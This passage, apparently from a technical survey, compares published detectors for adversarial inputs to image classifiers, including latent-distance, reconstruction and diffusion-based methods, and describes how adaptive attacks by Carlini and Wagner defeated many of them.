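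Researchers have found different layers to be most useful. Lee and colleagues tested a DenseNet and found that earlier blocks often gave a better score than the last block for DeepFool, an attack that looks for a nearby decision boundary. Ma and colleagues found that LID separated clean from adversarial inputs better in the deeper layers, and best at the softmax output. The full softmax vector may therefore contain useful information that its largest value alone does not.

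| Detector | Layers it reads | What it compares the input with | Adversarial inputs needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density (Feinman and colleagues) | last hidden layer | training images of the assigned class | no, unless combined with dropout uncertainty |
| Neighbour score (Carrara and colleagues) | one late pooling layer | labels of 1,000 neighbours | no |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours (Papernot and McDaniel) | every layer | labels of 75 neighbours per layer | no |
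| LID (Ma and colleagues) | every layer, including softmax | distances to 20 or 30 neighbours | yes |
| Mahalanobis distance (Lee and colleagues) | end of each block | closest class mean | for the layer weights and ε |

### Comparing the detectors on fixed attacks

Lee and colleagues compared their detector with LID and with a combination of kernel density and softmax confidence. The AUROC results below are for a ResNet, a common convolutional network design. The right-hand columns show results for detectors tuned only on FGSM.

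| Dataset and score | BIM, tuned on BIM | DeepFool, tuned on DeepFool | CW, tuned on CW | BIM, tuned on FGSM | DeepFool, tuned on FGSM | CW, tuned on FGSM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10: density + softmax | 82.3% | 81.1% | 55.9% | 16.2% | 76.8% | 56.3% |
| CIFAR-10: LID | 96.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 95.4% | 71.9% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10: Mahalanobis | 99.6% | 91.6% | 95.8% | 98.9% | 78.1% | 93.9% |
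| CIFAR-100: density + softmax | 83.7% | 80.2% | 77.4% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100: LID | 96.9% | 72.0% | 78.7% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-100: Mahalanobis | 96.9% | 85.3% | 91.8% | 96.4% | 82.0% | 91.0% |

The Mahalanobis detector was best or tied for best in every column, and its performance dropped little on attacks it had not been tuned on, except for DeepFool on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, however, after tuning on FGSM, it had an AUROC of 72.2% against DeepFool, compared with 84.3% for density and softmax confidence combined.

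Lee and colleagues report 95.8% for CW on CIFAR-10 as two different measures. Their introduction gives it as the share of attacks caught when 95% of clean images are accepted, but the results section and its table give it as an AUROC. An AUROC of 95.8% doesn't determine how many attacks a detector catches at a false-positive rate of 5%, or at the 0.1% rate that would be needed if attacks were rare.

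Results also varied widely between experiments. Against CW on CIFAR-10, LID had an AUROC of 98.9% in Ma and colleagues' test and 82.2% in Lee and colleagues'. Kernel density alone reached 91.4% in Ma and colleagues' test, while density combined with softmax confidence reached only 55.9% in Lee and colleagues'. Carlini and Wagner found that kernel density could detect their attack on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the originals. These experiments used different networks and different versions of the attack, and none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

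A high AUROC on a fixed attack is evidence that this attack, with these settings, produces unusual activations in this network. The detector therefore offers some protection against people who run published attack software without changing it. But the objective of a fixed attack includes only the label and the size of the perturbation, so the result does not show that an attacker would have trouble producing normal activations. Several of these detectors performed poorly in later tests in which attackers tried to do so.

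Testing on a new attack, as Ma and Lee and their colleagues did, addresses the narrower worry that a detector recognises only the attack it was trained on, but only for attacks that work in a similar way, such as by following the gradient of the network under attack. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, made adversarial inputs on one network and used them against another. LID was ineffective at characterising these inputs, even though the attacker had done nothing to evade it. They also varied the confidence of the attack and concluded from both sets of experiments that LID has limited ability to characterise adversarial inputs in general. Ma and colleagues had cautioned that they ran each attack with its default settings and had not looked for the strongest version.

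### Latent scores and softmax confidence on the same inputs

Few experiments compare softmax confidence with a latent score on the same attacked images. Papernot and McDaniel did so for traffic signs. The ordinary network mislabeled most FGSM and BIM images, often with softmax confidence above 0.9, while the latent score, called credibility, was below 0.5 for most attacked images.

This result is less decisive than it looks, because the two scales mean different things. A clean image can easily have a credibility below 0.5, and a threshold there might reject up to about half of them. A fair comparison would fix the same false-positive rate for both scores, which the paper's calibration plots do not allow. The same caution applies to the paper's results on unfamiliar images. A network trained on handwritten digits gave printed letters a mean softmax confidence of 33% and a mean credibility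 of 6%. Since its softmax confidence on real digits was almost always above 80%, a threshold on that score might have separated the letters quite well too.

Lee and colleagues compared the scores at a fixed false-positive rate of 5%, again using unfamiliar images instead of attacks. They showed photographs of house numbers to a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Softmax confidence detected 32.5% of them, and a single-layer Mahalanobis distance detected 54.5%. Adding more layers, shifting the input and tuning on house numbers raised the Mahalanobis detection rate to 96.4%, but it fell to 75.8% when they tuned on FGSM images instead. These three changes therefore accounted for more of the improvement from 32.5% to 96.4% than replacing softmax with a distance did.

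*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports the sharpest contrast between softmax confidence and latent distance. It alters CIFAR-10 images until they are hard to recognise but the network still gives them their original label. Because the label does not change, these inputs fall outside the usual definition of an adversarial input. The perturbations are also large, with an ℓ2 size of about 12 in one test. Thresholds on softmax confidence and on energy, another score computed from the logits, flagged about 0% of these inputs. The Mahalanobis distance flagged 100% until the attacker added a small penalty for distance from the class means.

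Other results suggest that output scores and latent scores detect different attacks. In Feinman and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, an attack that stopped at the decision boundary raised dropout uncertainty in 83.4% of images and lowered density in 76.4%. When the attack continued past the boundary, it raised uncertainty in only 4.0% of images but lowered density in 98.8%. Dropout uncertainty differs from softmax confidence, but both depend on how strongly the network's output favors one class, so both should work best near the boundary. DeepFool tends to stop close to the boundary, which may be why adding softmax confidence to density worked well against it on SVHN.

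*SafetyNet* (2017) uses a latent score that ignores much of what determines confidence. It takes a late layer of the network and replaces each activation with a code for the range it falls in. With one cut-off at zero, activations of 0, 0.3 and 2.1 become 0, 1 and 1. A support vector machine, a classifier that here works by comparing the code with stored examples, then decides whether the pattern is natural or adversarial:

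f(c) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + b

Here c is the new code, cᵢ is a stored code with label yᵢ, and αᵢ and b are learned numbers. The detector needs adversarial inputs for training. Multiplying every activation by ten would leave a code of zeros and ones unchanged. If that layer feeds the logits directly and has no constant terms, the same change multiplies the differences between logits by ten. With two classes, this raises a softmax confidence of 0.60 to 0.98. A threshold on confidence and a check on the code therefore respond to partly different properties of the input.

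A detector that combines density with softmax confidence can do far worse than chance on an attack it wasn't tuned on. In Lee and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, such a detector had an AUROC of 16.2% against BIM after tuning on FGSM, and only 3.1% on a DenseNet. Softmax confidence is the likelier cause, because Ma and colleagues' detector, which used density alone, reached 89.7% when they trained it on the fast gradient method and tested it on BIM-B. If FGSM lowers confidence and BIM raises it, a regression fitted to FGSM will treat BIM's high confidence as a sign that an image is clean, and this can outweigh a density score that correctly marks the image as adversarial. A simpler rule would set each threshold on clean images and reject an input that fails either test. High confidence could not then offset low density, but the false-positive rate could be as high as the sum of the two tests'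 rates.

The two kinds of score are also related, since softmax probabilities and kernel density are both computed from the last hidden layer. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes kernel density as a kind of combination of softmax confidence and non-ME, the entropy of the leftover probabilities for the classes the network did not predict. Outputs of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.9, 0.1, 0) have the same softmax confidence, but non-ME is higher for the first, where the leftover probability is evenly split, than for the second, where it is all on one class. The paper compares networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss, and with reverse cross-entropy, which encourages an even split.

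Training with reverse cross-entropy confines clean images to low-dimensional regions of the last hidden layer. A density detector can then accept a much smaller region without rejecting clean images, so an attacker has to control an input's position in that layer more precisely to get it accepted. Adversarial inputs made against a network trained with the usual loss reached the accepted region more easily. How well a support measure works therefore depends on how the network arranges its training data, which the defender can influence.

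### Newer networks and newer attacks

Most of these results come from convolutional networks and small images. Tests from 2026 extend them to diffusion-based attacks and to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate them to one another.

*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* compares a new detector with LID and the Mahalanobis distance. The tests include FGSM, BIM, CW and DeepFool attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Diff-PGD attacks on ImageNet. Diff-PGD, which is diffusion-based, should be a harder test for any support measure than attacks that add noise, because its images stay close to the natural distribution. On CIFAR-100, the new detector did worse than the Mahalanobis distance against CW and DeepFool. The paper attributes this to unstable covariance estimates when there are many dimensions and classes, so the older method's simple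 shared matrix may be an advantage there.

The Mahalanobis distance did less well on medical images. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applied it to three classifiers of radiological images and compared it with a new detector based on how the classifier's output responds to added noise. The Mahalanobis distance detected typical attacks well, but on all three classifiers it was less accurate than the new detector and raised more false alarms. The comparison is weakest for the vision transformer, ViT-B16, because the Mahalanobis detector used only one of its layers to save computation, whereas it used three for each of the two convolutional networks. Lee and colleagues had gained much of their accuracy on unfamiliar images by combining layers.

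*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) tested a distance-based adversarial detector on classifiers that separate real images from fake ones. The detector fitted a normal distribution to the last hidden activations of each class and scored an image by its distance to the nearer class mean. One of the classifiers combines SigLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with text, and DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. On this classifier, the detector's AUROC for adversarial images against all others was 0.515, barely above chance.

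JPEG compression was the main obstacle. Compressed real images lay farther from the mean of the real class than adversarial images did, and the AUROC for adversarial against compressed images was close to zero on both classifiers. Any threshold on this single-layer distance loose enough to accept most compressed images would therefore also accept nearly all the adversarial ones. Feinman and colleagues had counted randomly noisy images as clean, but compression changes an image in a more structured way and is far more common in practice. The deepfake paper suggests that compression mostly affects early layers and attacks mostly affect late ones, so a distance pooled over several layers might separate compressed images from adversarial ones.

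## Experiments with reconstruction error

Density and distance scores compare an input with stored training data, or with averages of them. A reconstruction detector instead uses the error that an autoencoder trained on clean data makes on a new input x:

E(x) = ‖x − dec(enc(x))‖

Here enc is the encoder and dec is the decoder. Training minimises the average error on clean images, so it requires no adversarial inputs. The defender sets the threshold using clean images held out from training.

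Reconstruction error should be informative if the code is a bottleneck, with too few numbers to describe every possible image. The autoencoder then has to use the code to describe how training images differ from one another. In the simplest case, natural images lie near a flat subspace, and the best linear autoencoder projects every input onto it. This projection reproduces a clean image almost exactly but removes the part of a perturbation that is perpendicular to the subspace, and the removed part adds to the reconstruction error.

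Real autoencoders also make errors on clean images, and these can hide a small perturbation. If the clean error has size e, and the autoencoder removes a part of the perturbation that has size r and is at right angles to that error, the new error is √(e² + r²). On a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, a perturbation of 8/255 per value has an ℓ2 size of at most 1.74. This would raise an illustrative clean error of 4 to at most 4.36, which could easily fall within the normal variation between images. On a handwritten digit, a perturbation of 0.3 per pixel can have an ℓ2 size of 8.4, which would raise a clean error of 2 to as much as 8.6. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that plain reconstruction error works only against large perturbations.

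One remedy is to give more weight to directions in which clean images hardly vary. Hendrycks and Gimpel did this with principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the training images vary along them. They divided an image's coefficient in each direction by its standard deviation, then used the variance of the lowest-ranked coefficients as the score. The lowest-ranked directions are roughly those a linear autoencoder would discard. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 100% for the fast gradient sign method and 92.8% for an iterative attack.

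An autoencoder flexible enough to copy any input also copies the adversarial perturbation, so its reconstruction error is close to zero for both clean and attacked images. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of attacks and defences, points out that an input with low reconstruction error is not necessarily close to the data manifold.

### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) combines a reconstruction detector with two other defences. Its autoencoders barely compress the input. The hidden layers of the CIFAR-10 autoencoder contain as many numbers as the image. It has three layers of 3 × 3 filters and no pooling, so each rebuilt pixel depends only on the 7 × 7 patch around it. To discourage plain copying, Meng and Chen added slight noise to the training images and trained the autoencoder to remove it. Such a network could detect unnatural pixel noise, but it doesn't process the object as a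 whole.

MagNet processes an input in three steps:

1. It rejects the input if the reconstruction error is above a threshold.
2. On CIFAR-10, it also runs the classifier on both the input and its reconstruction, and rejects the input if the two sets of class probabilities differ too much.
3. It passes any accepted input through an autoencoder, called the reformer, and classifies the result.

Meng and Chen added the second step because reconstruction error is less effective when it is small. A small change in pixels may still change the classifier's output a lot. They measure that change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each output from the mean of the two. They also apply temperature scaling, since softmax would otherwise give nearly the same probabilities for very different logits. For example, logits of (30, 10, 0) and (25, 18, 0) both give the first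 class a probability above 0.999. With T = 10, the probabilities are 0.84 and 0.63.

Meng and Chen set each of MagNet's detection thresholds on clean validation images. On MNIST, each of the two reconstruction detectors could reject at most 0.1% of them. On CIFAR-10, the limits were 0.5% for the reconstruction detector and 1% for each of two divergence detectors, with temperatures of 10 and 40. Adding MagNet lowered accuracy on clean test images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. The three CIFAR-10 limits add up to 2.5%, so the reformer probably caused part of the 3.8-point drop by making the classifier mislabel images it had classified correctly.

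The table gives the share of attacked images that MagNet either rejected or labelled correctly. The attacker knew the classifier but not MagNet.

| Attack | MNIST, classifier alone | MNIST, with MagNet | CIFAR-10, classifier alone | CIFAR-10, with MagNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepFool | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| CW, ℓ2 | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| CW, ℓ∞ | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
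| CW, ℓ0 | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |

Meng and Chen also tested their defence against six gradient-sign attacks on MNIST and report success rates of at least 99.2%. These tests were easy, because the unprotected classifier labelled 72% to 97% of the attacked images correctly.

None of these figures measures reconstruction error alone. When Meng and Chen varied the confidence of the CW attack on CIFAR-10, the reformer accounted for most of the defense's success at low confidence and the detectors for most of it at high confidence. At intermediate confidence both were weaker, though the combined rate stayed above 80%. The same pattern appears with an iterative ℓ2 attack, where MagNet handled 76.3% of images at a budget of 0.25 and 83.3% at 0.50, even though the larger perturbation fooled the classifier more often.

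Meng and Chen did not expect MagNet to withstand an attacker who knew its parameters, so they proposed training several autoencoders and picking one at random for each use. In a test of the reformer without the detectors, they trained eight autoencoders and penalised them for producing similar outputs. Accuracy on CW images made against one autoencoder was about 0% when MagNet used that same autoencoder and above 90% when it used another. With a random choice, accuracy was about 81%, roughly what one would expect if the attacker guesses correctly one time in eight. The experiment did not include an attack on all eight at once. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet is less effective against attacks that minimise ℓ1 distortion, even when the attacker does not know its parameters.

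### Drawing the predicted class

A reconstruction detector can look for a discrepancy larger than pixel noise if its decoder uses the classifier's predicted label. Suppose an attack makes the classifier label a 4 as a 9. A decoder told to draw a 9 will produce an image visibly different from the 4, even if the perturbation is tiny. The detector then tests whether the input looks like a member of its assigned class. If the wrong-region claim is true, that is enough for this test to work in pixel space.

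In an early version, Hendrycks and Gimpel fed an MNIST decoder the classifier's logits along with a bottleneck of only ten neurons. During training, the logits reliably indicate which digit to draw, so the ten neurons can encode other properties such as slant and thickness. An attack changes the logits and pushes the decoder toward the wrong digit, and ten neurons may be too few to correct it.

Hendrycks and Gimpel made the attack's penalty on ℓ2 size 1,000 times as large as in their other experiments. They scored each input by the mean difference between it and its reconstruction. This score had an AUROC of 96.2% and an AUPR, the area under the curve of precision against true-positive rate, of 96.6%. Random guessing would have given 50% on both measures in this test. They do not give a detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. They ran attacks designed to evade their softmax and principal-component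 detectors, but report none against this one.

*DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) ties the reconstruction more closely to the predicted class. It uses a capsule network, which has a separate group of neurons, called a capsule, for each class. The values inside a capsule, called pose parameters, describe how that class appears in the image. The method sets every capsule to zero except the one for the predicted class, and the decoder reconstructs the input from that capsule. The score is the ℓ2 distance between the input and the reconstruction.

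Frosst and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of distances for clean validation images, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. They compared the capsule network with two convolutional networks that had the same number of parameters. One rebuilt the image from the neurons for the predicted class, and the other from the entire last hidden layer. All three networks detected BIM attacks to some degree on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), but only the capsule network did so on SVHN. It was slightly less accurate on clean SVHN images, labelling 89.0% correctly, compared with 90.7% and 90.5% for the others.

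They also attacked all three networks with FGSM images generated using a separate network. The detectors flagged many perturbed images whose predicted labels had not changed. This is useful for spotting tampering, but it means the detection rate counts more than the wrong answers the detectors stop.

*Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) extended the method and again found that capsule networks detected attacks better than convolutional networks. On clean digits, reconstructions from the correct class's capsule were close to the input, while those from other capsules were much farther away. An attack that changes the winning capsule therefore tends to produce a large error unless the attacker also controls the reconstruction. Frosst and colleagues tried such an attack, and it could evade detection.

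The method also assumes that ℓ2 distance measures similarity reasonably well. Frosst and colleagues consider this roughly true for their three datasets but not for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For example, shifting a pattern of one-pixel black and white stripes by a single pixel changes every pixel by the maximum amount, though the two images look almost the same. A decoder for photographs might reconstruct the right object with slightly misplaced texture and still produce a large error.

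### Thresholds on both the code and the reconstruction

Ghosh, Losalka and Black (2018), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks Using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, made the autoencoder itself the classifier. A variational autoencoder adds random noise to its codes during training, so the decoder learns to handle a whole neighbourhood of each code. Ghosh and colleagues give every class its own centre μ in the latent space and minimise

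‖x − dec(enc(x) + noise)‖² + α‖enc(x) − μ_y‖²

for an image x of class y. The first term asks for a faithful reconstruction, the second pulls the code toward the centre of the correct class, and α sets the balance between them. The model labels a new input by the nearest centre. It rejects the input if the code is too far from that centre or if the reconstruction error is too high.

They set the thresholds with a rule equivalent to three standard deviations in one dimension. If the quantities followed the assumed normal distributions, each test would reject about 0.3% of clean inputs.

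To succeed, an attacker must move the code close to the wrong centre while keeping the image close to the original. A code near the wrong centre should make the decoder draw the wrong class, which will not match the image. The triangle inequality turns this into a condition. Let γ be the attacker's ℓ2 budget, τ the threshold on reconstruction error, and D the smallest distance from the original image to anything the decoder can draw from the accepted region of a wrong class. No attack can pass both tests if

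D > γ + τ

With D = 8, γ = 1.5 and τ = 3, the attack is impossible, because an accepted drawing must lie within γ + τ = 4.5 of the original, which is less than D. If the decoder is less accurate and the defender has to raise τ to 7 to accept clean images, this bound rises to 8.5 and no longer rules out the attack. The defence therefore depends on a tight threshold as well as on the separation between classes.

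D is hard to know because it depends on every code in the accepted region, including any "hole" where the decoder produces an image unlike the assigned class. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the noise added in training makes holes improbable. This is weaker than a proof that there are none, because an attacker searches for holes instead of sampling codes at random. They tested the model on MNIST, SVHN and COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects. They report that it rejected adversarial inputs instead of misclassifying them, and that it maintained high precision and recall on clean test data.

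Their method can also try to recover the right label for a rejected input. It searches for the code whose decoded image best matches the input, then assigns the class whose centre is nearest to that code. This takes an optimisation for every rejected input, whereas the ordinary test needs one pass through the encoder and one through the decoder.

### Autoencoders inside the classifier

A perturbation too small to affect reconstruction in pixel space may be much larger in a hidden layer. Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, therefore trained a separate autoencoder on the activations at the end of each block of a classifier. They took two numbers from each autoencoder. The reconstruction error measures how far the activations lie from the surface the autoencoder has learned, and the length of the code measures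 how unusual their position along that surface is.

Wójcik and colleagues tested two versions. For the first, they trained an isolation forest, which detects unusual points, on these numbers for clean images only. For the second, they trained a support vector machine on the full codes, using clean, noisy and adversarial images from 10% of the test set. The table compares the AUROC of both versions on a ResNet with that of the Mahalanobis distance, which they also trained on the attack under test.

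| Dataset and detector | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW | PGD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10: Mahalanobis, trained on attack | 99.9% | 99.6% | 91.6% | 95.8% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-10: autoencoders, trained on attack | 100.0% | 99.6% | 86.4% | 95.0% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10: autoencoders, clean data only | 97.2% | 94.9% | 78.2% | 74.3% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-100: Mahalanobis, trained on attack | 99.8% | 96.9% | 85.3% | 91.8% | 91.1% |
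| CIFAR-100: autoencoders, trained on attack | 100.0% | 99.5% | 78.0% | 96.4% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100: autoencoders, clean data only | 95.6% | 80.2% | 71.1% | 73.0% | 71.0% |

Across three datasets and two network designs, the autoencoders trained on attacks beat the Mahalanobis distance in 26 of 30 comparisons. However, most of the benefit against DeepFool, CW and PGD in the table came from training on the attack. Autoencoders trained only on clean data had an AUROC between 71% and 78% against these three attacks, which is too low for a detector that must rarely reject clean inputs.

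Reconstruction error was more useful than the length of the code. Replacing the full codes with these two numbers per layer lowered the attack-trained detector's average AUROC by only about one percentage point. FGSM images were already easy to detect in the earlier layers, while DeepFool, CW and PGD images mostly stood out in the last ones. Wójcik and colleagues found that running several three-layer encoders is faster than one pass through the classifier, but calculating the reconstruction errors also requires the decoders.

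Yousefi and Debroy (2026), in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, applied a similar idea to split inference, where a small device runs the first layers of a network and sends the activations to a server that runs the rest. Their attacker intercepts the activations, mixes the activations' latent code with another, and sends the decoded result. The attack has no perturbation budget on the original image, so it is a looser test than the others in this section.

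Yousefi and Debroy's basic detector combines reconstruction error with latent shift, a measure of how far the code lies from its expected position under a model trained on clean activations. On CIFAR-100 activations from VGG19, a convolutional network, it caught 94.5% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. Bursts of noise on the connection raised the false-positive rate to 30.1%. Such noise affected the classifier much less, lowering its accuracy by only 0.57 percentage points at a level they call severe.

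Noise of this kind affects few activations but changes them a lot, and squaring the errors magnifies the effect. If five activations have errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum of squares is 0.19. Replacing the last error with 9 raises the sum to 81.15, but the median stays at 0.2 and the median distance from it stays at 0.1. Yousefi and Debroy added these two statistics to the detector and trained a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around clean data.

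At the deepest VGG19 layer they tested, this raised the AUROC under moderate noise from 0.35–0.73, depending on attack strength, to 0.82–0.86. Under severe noise and a strong attack, the AUROC was only 0.56 at that layer but at least 0.99 at three earlier layers. Detection therefore depends heavily on the layer at which the device hands over to the server. The detector took 6.5 to 46.9 milliseconds per input on a server with a GPU.

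The attacks may have been easier to detect than they seem. At one layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, encoding and decoding the activations with the attacker's autoencoder had a reported attack success rate of 83%, even without mixing in another code. The detector may therefore have been partly recognising the autoencoder's poor reconstructions. The attacker also knew nothing about the detector and received no feedback from it.

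### Reconstruction error and likelihood

A generative model can also supply a likelihood, the probability density it assigns to an input. This is a different score from reconstruction error. A variational autoencoder is trained with a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here z is the code, q(z | x) the distribution of codes that the encoder assigns to x, p(z) the distribution the model assumes for codes in general, and E an average over q. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises unusual codes. An unfamiliar image may have a low reconstruction error if the decoder can rebuild it from a code that clean images almost never produce. Ghosh and colleagues guard against this with a threshold on the code.

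Likelihood can be higher on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, so it is not necessarily the better support measure, even though it includes both terms. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick et al. (2019) found that models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10's test images. A detector that rejects low likelihoods would then accept the house numbers more readily than the CIFAR-10 images.

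In high dimensions, a model can assign higher density to images it would almost never generate than to typical ones. Suppose a model represents images as 3,072 independent values, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Apart from a constant, the log-density of an image is minus half its squared length, which is about −1,536 for a typical image from the model. If the values instead had a standard deviation of 0.5, a typical image would have a log-density of about −384 under the same model, though the model would almost never generate it. House-number photographs similarly vary less than CIFAR-10 images, which makes it less surprising that a model trained on CIFAR-10 can assign them higher density.

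A detector with upper and lower thresholds could reject images with unusually high or low likelihood, but different images can still have the same likelihood. Nalisnick and co-authors tested unfamiliar images, so their result does not show how a small adversarial perturbation affects likelihood.

### Diffusion models and AEGIS

A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images in many small steps, can replace the autoencoder. The detector adds noise to an input, uses the model to remove it, and compares the result with the original, either by their pixels or by the classifier's outputs. The amount of noise limits how much of the input's detail is kept, as the bottleneck does in an autoencoder. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much removes details that the model then has to generate, which raises the error on clean images too. If the model removes the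 noise in 50 steps, each input requires 50 passes through it, compared with one for an ordinary autoencoder.

*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) starts from a generative adversarial network but does not use reconstruction. Such a network trains a generator to make images and a discriminator to judge them. The detector uses only the discriminator, trained to sort images into clean ones and five kinds of attack. It then makes ten altered versions of the input, for example by flipping or blurring it, and measures how much the classifier's labels and hidden activations change. A final classifier uses these measurements to choose one of the six categories and estimate its own uncertainty.

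On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the AUROC was 96.1% for FGSM, 94.2% for PGD, 91.0% for adversarial patches and 88.3% for geometric changes such as rotation. The discriminator alone wrongly rejected 3.8% of clean images. Because the discriminator was trained on the same kinds of attack, these results are closer to those of Wójcik and colleagues' attack-trained detector than to those of detectors trained only on clean data. The AUROC fell to 86.5% for a combination of PGD and geometric changes that was absent from training. Boughdiri and colleagues did not measure running time, but the ten altered versions require ten extra passes through the classifier.

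## Retests with stronger attacks and with attackers who know the detector

Nearly all the detection rates for latent and reconstruction scores come from attacks on the classifier alone. An attacker who knows about the detector must fool the classifier and keep the detector's score in its normal range. Most of these scores, including distance to a class mean, kernel density and reconstruction error, make this possible because they are differentiable functions of the input, like the logits. The attacker can therefore calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the score, just as the fast gradient sign method does for the training loss.

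The two goals may conflict, and then the attacker needs a larger perturbation. Suppose the classifier and the detector both respond linearly near an image, and either goal alone would need a change of ℓ2 size 1. If the best directions for the two goals are at an angle θ, the smallest change that achieves both has size

1 / cos(θ/2)

This is 1.4 at 90°, 2 at 120° and 3.9 at 150°. The attack becomes impossible only at 180°, where progress towards one goal undoes progress towards the other. Real networks are not linear, but the formula suggests why a detector is more likely to force a larger perturbation than to prevent the attack.

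Scores that count neighbours change in jumps, so they have no useful gradient. This stops the simplest attacks, but the adversarial inputs still exist, and an attacker may find another way to reach them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on a lack of useful gradients.

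### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with zero, limited and perfect knowledge of the detector. They measured robustness by the mean ℓ2 distance from an image to the nearest input they could find that received a chosen wrong label and passed the detector.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who ignored the detector. Many of the original tests had used weak attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method. The fully informed attacker then defeated all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two added a substantial amount, but only on simple datasets.

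Kernel density, which compares an input's last hidden layer with those of training images in its assigned class, detected the fixed attack on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image had a higher density than the original 80% of the time, although the attack was not designed to raise it. This figure compares each adversarial image with its original and is not a detection rate, but a rule that flags low density is unlikely to work when the attack usually raises it. Evidently, not every adversarial input has low density, although Feinman and colleagues had found the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result with their own network and version of the attack.

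On MNIST, the fully informed attacker succeeded against kernel density, but the mean distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice. Carlini and Wagner aimed for a density above that of half the training images. This was stricter than any practical detector would be, because a threshold there would reject about half of all clean digits. At a threshold that accepted most clean digits, the attacker should need less distortion.

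In a further test, the attack succeeded with the same distortion even without the defender's data. The defender used 95% of the training images, and the attacker estimated densities from the other 5%.

Dropout uncertainty, Feinman and colleagues' other score, held up best. It caught 75% of the attacks not adapted to it on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. It still caught 60% of the adversarial inputs from Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. They traced that attack's failure to an objective that was hard to optimise, changed the objective, and then succeeded 98% of the time. The first attack alone would have made the detector seem more robust than it was. The successful attack needed about five times as much distortion on CIFAR-10 as an attack on the unprotected network, and they describe this detector as the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

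Two other detectors use the classifier's hidden layers. For one, Metzen and colleagues attached a second neural network to these layers and trained it on adversarial inputs. It caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10, but only 81% of Carlini and Wagner's fixed attacks, with a false-positive rate of 28%. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector could evade it with 34% more distortion, and the resulting images still looked identical to the originals.

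Li and Li's detector applies principal component analysis to each convolutional layer and accepts an input only if a linear classifier at every layer accepts it. Li and Li reported that the first classifier caught 80% of attacks on ImageNet with no false positives. Against Carlini and Wagner's fixed attack on CIFAR-10, it caught 56% with a false-positive rate of 40%. False positives accumulate because any layer can reject an input, and the full detector rejected 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 92% of clean digits.

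### The blank border of MNIST

Hendrycks and Gimpel's principal-component detector looked effective on MNIST for a reason largely unrelated to adversarial inputs. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that clean and attacked digits had similar weights on the leading components while attacked digits had far larger weights on the last ones, and then looked for the cause.

MNIST digits sit in the middle of a 28 × 28 grid, so the pixels around the border are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 of the 784 principal components mostly describe these border pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images. An ordinary attack isn't restricted to the digit, and it makes some of the border pixels slightly grey. A detector that divides each component by its standard deviation, as Hendrycks and Gimpel's does, then produces an enormous score even if the change is tiny.

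An attacker who knows this can evade the detector. Attacked digits that differed from the originals only in the leading components passed it. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and attacked CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no blank border. But Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported good results on CIFAR-10 too, so the border cannot explain all their results. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works, which may leave less for the detector to find.

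Results on MNIST were also misleading for kernel density, which was among the most effective of the ten detectors on digits but useless on photographs. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend testing on more than MNIST. They also recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, and releasing code, which the designers of seven of the ten detectors had not done.

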